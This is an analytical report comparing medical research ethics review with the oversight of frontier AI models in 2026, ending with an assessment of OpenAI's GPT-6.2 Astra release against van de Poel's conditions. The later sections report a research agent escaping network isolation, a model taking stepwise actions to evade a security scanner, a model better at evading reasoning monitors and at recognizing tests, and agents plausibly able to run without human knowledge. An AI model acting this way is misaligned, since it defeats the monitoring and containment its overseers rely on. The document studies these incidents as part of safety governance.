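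The survey probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the chairs answered alone, about procedures described in a few words, while a real board has the full plan and can discuss it. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centers between 2006 and 2009, covering 104 reviews. They identified the Common Rule criteria that each application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether the board raised them.

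The boards never mentioned the comparison of risks and benefits in 52 (57%) of the 91 reviews where it needed discussion. They overlooked reducing risks less often, in 17 of 82 reviews. They discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and asked questions or requested changes about it in 92. One likely reason for the difference is that members can edit the text of a consent form, while the word "reasonable" gives them little guidance on how to compare risks and benefits.

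Members who didn't discuss the balance of risks and benefits may still have compared them and seen no need to comment because the balance was obviously fine to them. Lidz told Relias Media, in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything." He suggested that trained staff could check privacy protections against a list, which would leave the board more time for safety and risk.

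Committees describe their own work more favorably. In *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia*, 23 of the 26 committees surveyed reported that they assess whether risks are reasonable in relation to benefits. Lidz and colleagues' recordings suggest treating such answers with caution.

Boards are much more consistent when they have a chart to follow, but no such chart exists for deciding whether a risk is reasonable. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked 313 approved studies against the government's charts for deciding what level of review a study needs. For the 140 studies that went to a full board, the boards' choices matched the charts 97.8% of the time.

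Boards also judge scientific merit inconsistently, and the value of a study's findings depends on that merit. Kusterbeck's *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (2025) reports this inconsistency from research by Michael Wilkes and colleagues, who examined boards' written procedures.

*Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research* (2005) describes how boards respond to uncertainty about harm with caution but accept uncertainty about scientific results as a normal and even desirable part of progress. This works well enough for a blood-pressure trial. A reviewer of a frontier model would have to decide how far to extend that acceptance to a company's hopes of curing cancer when the dangers are just as uncertain.

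### Whether disagreement means poor protection

Schrag, a historian and longtime critic of ethics review, thinks committees do little good in the social sciences. He reports that when 18 committee chairs received the same proposal, their responses varied widely. He also cites a sociologist who watched three university committees and found that all three judged proposals partly by the number of spelling mistakes. Another board, chaired by someone whose expertise included window tinting and defrosters, blocked interviews with failed suicide bombers.

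Schrag argues that nobody has shown systematic abuse by social scientists, before or after ethics review began, so he thinks their good record is not evidence that the committees prevent abuse. His collection is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that the system's creators had medical experiments in mind, where abuse did occur. His complaint about reviewers' expertise still applies to AI. A board of doctors could not tell whether a company had tested a model properly, and AI engineers might know little about epidemics or fraud.

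The political scientist Rebecca Tapscott argues in *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* (2025) that better-informed committee members would not solve the problem. Medicine has a shared account of harm and benefit, she says, while the social sciences exist partly to question what counts as either. She examines four real controversies and concludes that the arguments for and against each study cannot be resolved, so a committee's decision reflects the views of its members and institution. She allows that society may still want such decisions, but thinks a committee's approval should carry less authority as proof that a study is ethical.

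Tapscott's objection applies to only some of the harms from frontier AI. People disagree about whether it is bad for a model to replace translators or make voters more skeptical of the news, but almost everyone agrees that an epidemic is bad. A reviewer could therefore claim more authority to refuse a model because it might help someone start an epidemic than because it might change how people read the news.

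Boards can also disagree without protecting people badly. Suppose one board refuses to expose healthy children to more than a one-in-200,000 chance of death, and another sets the limit at one in 50,000. They would disagree about the antibiotic, but both would keep children out of seriously dangerous studies. Morton observed eight British committee meetings that considered 17 applications (*Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, 2021). She interprets the members' work as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about a particular case until the two fit. Careful people could do this and still reach different answers.

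This defense shows only that inconsistent boards could be protecting people. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) write in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that there is still no strong evidence that complying with review boards protects participants. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a good comparison would need similar studies that no board had reviewed.

Disagreement among reviewers is more dangerous for frontier models than it is in medicine. When a Milwaukee hospital's review board refused the PolyHeme trial, the trial did not enroll that hospital's patients, even though boards elsewhere had approved it. Unless reviewers of frontier models coordinate, the most permissive one decides for everybody, because a swindler can use a model approved in one country to steal the savings of people in a country whose reviewer refused it.

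### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American review boards are not allowed to consider the long-range effects of using a study's findings, a restriction that Waeiss and colleagues write exists in no other country. In 2020, Bernstein, Levi and others created a separate panel at Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider these effects. The panel has leverage because the university's institute for human-centered AI does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

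Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project could pose to society, to particular groups and to people in other countries, and how they will reduce them. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel passes some proposals with comments and asks other applicants to respond. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* says this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

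In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for responses on 16, including all six large grants, and eventually supported every one. Bernstein and colleagues found that panelists raised issues the researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals.

One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that a tutor rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, to test it with diverse groups of students and to work with experts on educational equity. A team building a sensor to detect workplace stress initially promised only to take privacy seriously. After talking with the panel, it agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper about it.

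A third team wanted to analyze satellite and similar images for environmental purposes. It argued that authoritarian governments could already build such tools for surveillance, so its own models would add little danger. AI companies make the same argument about their rivals' models. The panel replied that the team was assuming those governments would find other data more attractive, but approved the project without asking for a response.

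The published version of the study, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), reports that all the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and that 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name something specific they had changed, though one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others were at too early a stage to say. The study had no comparison group, and some researchers had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review.

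A medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives." The panel was much better at finding risks and suggesting remedies than at judging how much risk was too much. Lidz and colleagues found this same step missing from more than half of the board reviews where it needed discussion.

The panel's members reported in Stanford HAI's (2024) response to a government request for information that, by November 2024, they had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. They had found a risk of bias in 80% of the projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers building a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publicize the program's intended uses and monitor how people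 used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted officials and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help. The panel then developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

These later figures show that a university can regularly review effects on society without halting research, but they count only reviews and worries, not whether the panel has prevented any harm. The panel's members now also say that if the remaining risk is too great, they tell the funder why they think the benefits do not outweigh it.

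Waeiss and colleagues, who include leaders of the Stanford review, oppose giving the same task to ordinary boards, which they consider overworked and poorly trained for it. They want panels to coach researchers, whom they regard as the main safeguard. They worry most about scale, because reviewing thousands of proposals takes a lot of professors' time and can become a formality. Scale would be less of a problem for frontier AI, since only a few companies build such models. But relying on researchers' conscience would work less well there, because a company's staff may want to be careful while its managers want to release a model before a rival does.

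The grant also has no exact equivalent in a company that spends its own money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that industry could tie review to other resources, such as permission to hire. For a frontier company, computing power would be a better choice because nobody can train a large model without it. A panel that had to approve each large training run would see the plans while the company could still change them.

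### Who judges frontier models at the end of 2026

**Company safety committees.** A committee inside the company can see almost everything, including failed tests and unreleased models. It can weigh benefits, though it may count revenue as one, which a research board would not. Its members depend on the company for their pay or position. It can block a release only if the company's leaders have given it that power and respect its decision.

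Such insiders can tell the public something different from what they tell each other. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

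METR, an outside evaluator, found this difference. The nonprofit, based in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and examines companies' claims about risk. Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

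In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

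Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. Research boards also read confidential material. But redactions weaken METR much more than confidentiality weakens a board, because METR can only publish and its influence depends on convincing readers, while a board can refuse a study without persuading outsiders.

METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic, which gives it access. METR (2026) wrote in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

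Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running in this way. A company may find it easier to publish evidence of such a danger than evidence of how it makes progress. In all this work, METR assessed risks but not benefits.

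On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing the deadline. Standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before they have agreed standards to check against.

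A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose five firms offer to audit a dangerous model, and each would object to it 90% of the time. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A government could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors. It is still unclear how much the auditors under the accord will see, and their announced task is to monitor safety, not weigh benefits. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who objects cannot use it to stop a release.

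**The US government.** Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may give national security agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The government has other powers, such as export controls, but they were not designed to weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

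**The European Commission** has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine companies, and it does not depend on them for money or permission. But companies don't need its approval before releasing a model, and it could consider benefits only indirectly, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

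| Body | Independent of the company? | Sees the evidence? | Weighs benefits too? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research review board, for comparison | Partly, since it often belongs to the same institution | What the researchers submit | Yes | Yes, beforehand |
| Company safety committee | No | Almost all of it | Yes, possibly including revenue | Only if company leaders allow it |
| METR | Mostly, but it needs the company's permission | Much of it, though it cannot publish it all | No | No |
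| Auditors under the accord | Partly, since the company hires them | Unclear | Not part of the announced task | No |
| US early access | Yes | The model, if the company agrees | Unclear | Not under the June order |
| European Commission | Yes | It can demand documents and access | Not as a condition of release | Not beforehand, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |

Only the company's own committee clearly weighs benefits against risks, and it is the least independent of the reviewers. The outside bodies mostly assess how dangerous a model is. METR's finding of low risk, for example, is not enough to determine whether a release is reasonable.

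### Whether licensing would favor the largest companies

The obvious way to fill this gap would be to require companies to get a license from an independent body before releasing a frontier model. A common objection is that licensing favors incumbents. A company with thousands of employees can easily afford to spend a few million dollars on an application, but the same cost might bankrupt a company with thirty. Large companies can also help write the rules, and may ask for requirements they already meet. During a long review, a newcomer has nothing to sell, while established companies can keep selling their existing models.

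The voluntary American system has already caused complaints of this kind. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August 2026 that the government planned to brief leading companies on its rules for early review but would not say whether it would publish them. Companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join a system whose terms they had not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

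Their complaint is mainly about secrecy, and licensing does not have to be secret. The rules for research boards are public, and a small company such as Northfield Laboratories could read them and win approval for its PolyHeme trial. A government could also charge for reviews in proportion to a company's revenue and exempt models well below the frontier. But it could not fairly exempt a small company that had built a very dangerous model, because the model would endanger people just as much as if a large company had built it.

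The government could publish which dangers it tests for and how much risk it will accept, but keep the test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass.

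## Monitoring, stopping, and an adapted test applied to one model release

People who approve a drug trial or a new AI model must decide before anyone knows how it will turn out. Medical researchers therefore treat approval as provisional. They expose a few people first, monitor them, and agree beforehand on which results would stop the trial. Van de Poel has made the fullest attempt to apply this approach to new technologies, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a good test of it.

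### How a trial stays under review

The study of a blood-pressure drug in thirty healthy volunteers is a phase 1 trial, in which researchers look mainly for harm. In phase 2, they give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with the usual treatment in several hundred or several thousand patients. If regulators then let the company sell the drug, doctors keep reporting side effects, because some are too rare to detect in a trial.

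Starting small helps only if researchers wait to see what happens. In London in March 2006, researchers gave six healthy men an experimental drug called TGN1412, a few minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If the researchers had waited a day after dosing the first man, the other five would not have received the drug. European regulators later recommended such a gap for risky new drugs.

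Under the Common Rule, the review committee must also normally reassess a study with more than minimal risk at least once a year until the researchers have only data left to analyze. Yearly review is too slow to protect patients from a drug that is killing them, so large trials often have a data monitoring board, made up of a few doctors and at least one statistician who have no stake in the result. This board can see how each group of patients is doing even when the patients' own doctors don't know who is getting the drug. It advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

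Monitoring boards usually work with stopping rules that they and the researchers agree on in advance. Suppose researchers expect one patient in 100 to faint and injure herself on the blood-pressure drug. They might agree to pause the trial if five or more of the first 100 patients are injured. If *p* is the true rate of injury, the chance of a pause is

1 − Σ (100 choose *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summing over *k* from 0 to 4.

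The table compares this rule with a stricter one that pauses the trial after two injuries.

| True rate of injury | Chance of a pause at two injuries | Chance of a pause at five injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected | 26% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 81% | 18% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 98% |

The stricter rule would interrupt about a quarter of trials in which nothing is wrong. The looser one almost never does that, but it usually misses a drug three times as dangerous as expected, so the board would need to check again after 200 and 300 patients. Neither rule is correct in itself, but choosing one beforehand matters because a sponsor who has already spent millions of dollars can nearly always explain away the fifth injury.

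Boards also stop trials early because a drug is working, but they ask for stronger evidence. If a board checks a useless drug five times and each time accepts a result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, it has about a 14% chance of declaring the drug a success.

A monitoring board does not guarantee safety. The PolyHeme trial had one, and more patients died in the group that received the blood substitute than in the control group.

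### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel starts from a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel would rather introduce the technology gradually and learn from what happens than try to predict its effects better, as many writers do. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. Google's computerized glasses were experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

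He looked for suitable conditions in the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's approval criteria. He labeled each article with one or more of the four principles of bioethics set out by the philosophers Beauchamp and Childress: avoiding harm (non-maleficence), doing good (beneficence), respect for autonomy, and justice. The only articles that didn't fit were those that merely explained the code and two that assigned a duty to particular people, which he labeled "responsibility". He found nothing about justice in the Nuremberg Code.

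The four principles are so broad that it would be hard to write a research rule outside them, so the good fit is not very strong evidence that they are the right ones. The exercise is more useful as an inventory of rules. Van de Poel grouped similar articles and asked whether each rule still made sense when nobody can list the subjects and the risks may be unknown.

| Principle | Condition | Closest medical rule | What van de Poel changed |
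|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Nuremberg: no other method would give the results | Very little |
| Avoiding harm | 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy | Common Rule and Helsinki: monitoring; privacy | Combined two rules |
| Avoiding harm | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Nuremberg and Helsinki: readiness to stop | Very little |
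| Avoiding harm | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | All three: minimize risk; Nuremberg: no expected death or disabling injury | Dropped the outright ban |
| Avoiding harm | 5. Deliberate scaling up, to limit harm and learn more | The same duties to limit harm | Added Karl Popper's idea of small social experiments |
| Avoiding harm | 6. Flexibility, and no lock-in to the technology | The same duties | Added Collingridge's advice to keep options open |
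| Avoiding harm | 7. No undermining of resilience | The same duties | Added Aaron Wildavsky's idea of preparing for surprises |
| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit | Nuremberg: results that benefit society | Dropped the comparison with risk |
| Doing good | 9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment | Qualified researchers, sound design, a written protocol | Replaced one trained experimenter with many actors |
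| Autonomy | 10. Information for the subjects | Informed consent | Separated information from consent |
| Autonomy | 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Informed consent; ethics committee | Replaced individual with collective consent |
| Autonomy | 12. Influence for subjects over how the experiment runs and whether it stops | Informed consent | Gave subjects a say that patients rarely have |
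| Autonomy | 13. Freedom to withdraw | Nuremberg and Helsinki: the right to leave | Very little |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion, extra protection or special benefit for vulnerable subjects | Common Rule and Helsinki: vulnerable subjects | Let any one of the three be enough |
| Justice | 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Several Helsinki rules, such as access to the treatment after the trial | Replaced specific rules with a general one |
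| Justice | 16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation | Helsinki: compensation for injured subjects | Put reversibility first |

Conditions 5 to 7 serve the purpose that prediction serves in medicine by requiring people to move in small steps, keep alternatives available and be able to recover from whatever goes wrong.

Helsinki requires medical researchers to register their studies publicly and publish the results, but van de Poel's list includes neither duty. This gap matters for AI because a company could monitor a model closely, learn that it deceives its users and tell nobody, while its rivals went on to release models with the same fault.

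Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it. A release that fails some of the conditions might therefore still be acceptable, but someone would have to give the overriding reasons.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, on November 17. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the card at length and criticizes it. OpenAI rates models on their most dangerous abilities. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity, and "High", one level lower, for biological and chemical dangers and for the ability to improve AI. None of the models OpenAI had previously released reached High for self-improvement.

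OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the September predecessor, explains that a Critical model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A day after the new card, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the document, says that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence for safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

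During research, OpenAI keeps models off the internet behind several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Staff can start using a model only after OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work by staff. Before OpenAI releases its most capable models to the public, it brings in outside testers. After release, staff and AI agents search for accounts that are misusing the models.

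OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, also calls for developers to set out in structured documents why they think training is safe before any frontier training run of a certain kind continues. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that making such arguments equally rigorous for AI is hard.

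These procedures provide evidence on twelve of the conditions, which the table covers briefly.

| Condition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other way to learn | Partly met | OpenAI tested the model in isolation and in staff use first, but the model shows more signs than its predecessor of recognizing tests, which makes good results less informative |
| 2. Monitoring | Partly met | OpenAI monitors nearly all use of its frontier models, but in some tests this one is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning |
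| 4. Containment | Partly met | OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet; resistance to prompts that trick the model into giving dangerous help had fallen, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI only partly repaired this |
| 7. Resilience | Undeterminable | The same skills help attackers break into a hospital's computers and help the hospital find the flaw first |
| 8. Social benefit | Met | Faster coding and office work are enough for this undemanding condition |
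| 9. Responsibilities | Partly met | Roles within OpenAI are clear, but customers, governments and rival companies have no agreed roles |
| 10. Information | Partly met | The system card is public and reports setbacks, but most people exposed to the model will never read it |
| 11. Democratic approval | Unmet | Neither American nor EU law required a public body to approve the release |
| 12. Influence | Unmet | Customers can complain, but the people exposed have no say in whether OpenAI stops |
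| 13. Withdrawal | Unmet | Canceling a subscription doesn't protect anyone from what other people do with the model |
| 14. Vulnerable people | Partly met | The predecessor had stricter limits for users under 18, but such limits can't protect a pensioner from a swindler who uses the model |
| 15. Fair distribution | Undeterminable | Paying customers get the most direct benefits, while nobody knows yet who will suffer the harm |

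The verdict on responsibilities depends on how much it matters that everyone with a defined role works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This arrangement is clearer than those at many companies, but independent monitoring boards for drug trials exclude the drug company's own managers, and outside evaluators of frontier models have little power to stop anything.

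### Gradual scaling up

OpenAI's three stages look rather like trial phases, but the last step is a very large one. According to its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI first offered the predecessor to a limited set of organizations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new model as a product for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and outside developers. In medical terms, the last step is like going from a phase 1 trial to general sale in a week. A few days can show whether a model gives dangerous answers to common questions, but not whether swindlers have started using it, because their victims may take weeks to notice.

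OpenAI could limit the number of users for longer. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing capacity. It could use the same control to leave time for safety checks. The condition is partly met, since the early stages are real but the public stage is very short.

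Gradual release works well for harms that happen often enough for a company to count them. Suppose a fault in a model seriously harms one user in 50,000, and the company releases the model to 1,000 people, then 100,000, then 10 million. It will probably see no cases at the first stage. At the second, it can expect two cases and has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If it stops there, it prevents about 200 cases at the third stage.

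This reasoning fails for a harm that happens once and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. A company would have no chance to stop after it happened, and the absence of deaths among 100,000 users is very little evidence about a small chance of killing everyone.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how many people a model puts at risk. A drug trial with fewer patients can usually hurt fewer people, but a model can endanger outsiders before it has any customers, as OpenAI's internal research model did when it broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it sometimes runs models on a larger scale in research than after release, and gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A model capable of causing a catastrophe could do so once staff start using it, because it then gets access to the internet and to the company's internal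 messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk.

Defenders of staged release can reply that it still catches lesser failures, which may warn of greater ones. OpenAI describes a case that supports them, in which a model working on a long task took a series of steps to get around a security scanner. Each step looked acceptable on its own, and the model's reasoning included the stated aim of avoiding the scanner. OpenAI paused staff use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards so that monitors judge whole sequences of actions. If staff had not used the model first, customers might have discovered the problem.

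The reply is a good reason to keep the stages and lengthen them. How far it applies to the worst harms depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether people can see them. The model that evaded the scanner announced what it was doing. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to recognize tests more often and is better at getting past monitors, so a stage with no observed failures is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a year earlier.

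### The ability to stop

OpenAI's record on stopping is better than its record on scaling up. On August 18, it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days later, with stronger protections.

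The second pause followed an incident on September 20. A research agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated the cause and blocked the gap in two independent places.

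OpenAI now has a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The cutoff works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and the models also stop if the control system breaks down. This is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so two hours spent deciding what an alert means could still lose most of the advantage. OpenAI has removed that delay for one kind of event. If monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. This is a stopping rule in the medical sense, with the limit set at a single case.

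The condition is partly met, because the rule covers research jobs but not a model already on sale. OpenAI can withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra because the model runs on servers the company controls, but after release it relies on investigating incidents and deciding how to respond. A closer equivalent of the blood-pressure rule would be a public commitment to suspend the model's coding tools after, say, three confirmed break-ins that depended on the model. The pauses in training show that OpenAI will accept a delay, but it may be less willing to withdraw a product that customers pay for.

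A more basic difficulty is that one company's halt doesn't bind its rivals. If a drug company stops a trial, patients stop receiving the drug because nobody else is giving it to them. But while OpenAI paused for eleven days, other companies remained free to train models with similar abilities. Van de Poel's condition assumes that someone can stop the experiment. OpenAI can do so if the experiment is GPT-6.2 Astra, but no single company can if it is the development of frontier AI.

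A company that stops alone risks losing its lead to a less careful one, which makes the next halt harder to justify to its staff and investors. OpenAI's leaders seem to see this problem. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, though agreement might be difficult. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but neither this promise nor the pause Altman discussed is an agreement yet.

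### Lock-in

A customer can become dependent on a particular model, and a society can become dependent on AI in general. OpenAI has kept customers' dependence on any one model fairly weak. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a customer who can switch to a new version that quickly can often switch back.

The second kind is growing quickly. The announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes another company that was building the model into Devin, an AI programmer, on launch day. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents based on the same model, which it describes as able to handle everything. A business that gives such agents its bookkeeping may let its bookkeepers go, and it can't replace them quickly. Withdrawing one model would then do little harm if a similar one was available, but withdrawing all of them because of a shared dangerous fault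 could stop the business from operating.

GPT-6.2 Astra can help to improve AI, so its code and ideas may end up in its successors. If it has a hidden fault, OpenAI might still have to find those contributions after retiring it.

The condition is partly met, because OpenAI can easily change the model but has done less to make sure customers can still manage without one. A company that took lock-in seriously might require customers who run power stations or hospitals to show that they could work for a week without the model. That would be expensive, and some customers would probably choose a competitor that didn't require it.

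### Harm that cannot be undone

Some of the harm GPT-6.2 Astra could do is reversible. If someone uses it to steal money from a bank account, the bank can often return the money. But nobody can make a leaked medical record private again, and if an attack on a hospital kills a patient, compensation is the only remedy. Stopping the model would not reverse these harms or remove everything it had already given people, such as a working method for attacking a water company.

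Other developers can also train their own models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation, so some of its abilities may survive after the original is no longer available. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for this release.

When harm is irreversible, van de Poel requires compensation. Victims of AI mostly have to rely on ordinary liability law. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that new AI laws should not weaken this liability and that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under that standard, a patient's family would get nothing from a company that had been careful. Neither van de Poel's condition nor the Helsinki rule behind it depends on fault. A fund that all frontier companies paid into would come closer to meeting van de Poel's condition.

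No fund could compensate anyone for extinction, so the condition is unmet for the gravest harms, and it is hard to see how any company could meet it. This exposes a weakness in the framework. Applied strictly, the condition would forbid any release with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. If people instead treat it as a duty that other reasons can override, they have to decide how small the chance must be and how large the benefits. Van de Poel left out that comparison because he thought people usually know too little to make it. His other conditions can take its place for most technologies, since people can watch the harm begin and correct it, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from the harm.

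### A wait before the next model

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would delay the use of powerful models to help build their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

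OpenAI's staged release controls who may use a model, and Amodei's proposed wait would add a missing control on what its makers may use it for. Researchers could use the wait to look for faults before the model passed them on. The model could still be used for other work, so the wait would delay the benefits less than a ban on release.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build such AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so AI is unlike a throw of dice with fixed odds. This is a fair point against treating any estimate of the risk as permanent, but it doesn't show that the precautions companies now take are enough.

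Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for such research. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and the model's alignment with its makers' intentions. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

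Häggström (2026) disagrees in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Even if six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI begins to improve itself, which he considers optimistic, six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks.

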